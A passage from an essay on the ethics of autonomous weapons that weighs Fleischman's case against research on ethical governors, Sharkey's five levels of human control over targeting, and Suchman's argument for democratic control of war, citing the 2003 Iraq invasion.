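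A moratorium can also be weaker than it looks. Arkin thought the Pentagon's original 2012 directive was almost a moratorium because it restricted the development and use of certain lethal robots. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and by 2026 its targeting doctrine described completely autonomous systems as a possible requirement.

The computer scientist William Fleischman argues that nobody should develop or deploy autonomous weapons that can kill. He considers research on an ethical governor for them immoral too, because it is a smokescreen that makes developing the weapons look legitimate. He thinks engineers and scientists have a duty to condemn such work as well as to stay out of it. He draws on Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can, and on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned that accountability weakens when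 many people contribute to a program and everyone treats bugs as unavoidable.

Fleischman's conclusion follows easily if one already accepts that the weapons are wrong and that the governor's main effect is to disguise this. The second claim is weaker, because there is little evidence that governments have relied on the governor at all. He also needs to weigh what would be lost if researchers generally refused such work. Diller and colleagues could not have warned against using their drone near bystanders if nobody had been willing to build the test.

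Fleischman's case is stronger against some kinds of work than others. An engineer who improves a governor for an army that plans to use it in cities helps make that plan possible. One who measures the errors of a finished weapon for a court, a legislature or the Red Cross helps people who may want to stop it. Both jobs need the same skills and may use the same software. Before accepting a contract, an engineer could ask whether she may publish a bad result and whether anyone who reads it has the power to reject the weapon. If the answer to both is no, her work can improve the weapon or its reputation but can hardly prevent its use, and Fleischman's advice seems right.

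### Suchman on democratic control

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over each attack. Suchman's 2025 chapter sets out Sharkey's list of five arrangements, from most control to least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
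5. A program selects the target and starts the attack without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey accepts the first arrangement and possibly the second. The list is useful because it separates these from the third and fourth, where an army could truthfully say that a human is in the loop while giving that person little to decide. But the list covers only the last stage of a war, the choice of targets, and a person could choose every target carefully in an invasion that should never have happened.

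Suchman therefore wants to extend the idea of control from weapons to the military institutions that use them. In her view, everyone in whose name a state fights should share that control. She asks what kinds of democratic government could hold leaders to account for starting a war as well as for how they conduct it, and whether meaningful control might include refusing to deploy a weapon because the war is illegal. Arkin's governor does not allow for such a refusal, because it starts from the mission it receives.

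Her main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates before a vote on the war. She hoped publication would keep Britain out of the war. British prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use it to examine the war's legality. The invasion went ahead despite the leak and enormous protests.

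Suchman blames the power of interests that benefit from militarism. The example also shows a difficulty for her proposal, because the US Congress and the British House of Commons both voted for the war, partly on the basis of false intelligence. Voters might likewise approve of autonomous weapons, particularly if they believed the weapons would keep their own soldiers safe. Suchman could reply that a decision based on false information is not the kind of control she means, but then her proposal depends on what citizens can find out.

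She supports arms control and limits on automation, but worries that the idea that war can be rationally controlled makes more radical disarmament seem unrealistic. That may be true, but disarmament is a much larger aim than keeping people in charge of force. Someone who rejects disarmament could still want a legislature to decide whether to automate force.

For that purpose, legislators would need to know how often a weapon misidentified people in tests, under what conditions, and who had set its limits on civilian harm. Engineers can produce most of this information, but they may not be free to release it. The department that wants the weapons controls much of the evidence a legislature would need to refuse them. According to NDTV, the latest public edition of the American targeting doctrine dates from 2018, and DARPA expected its ASIMOV contractors to need permission before publishing.
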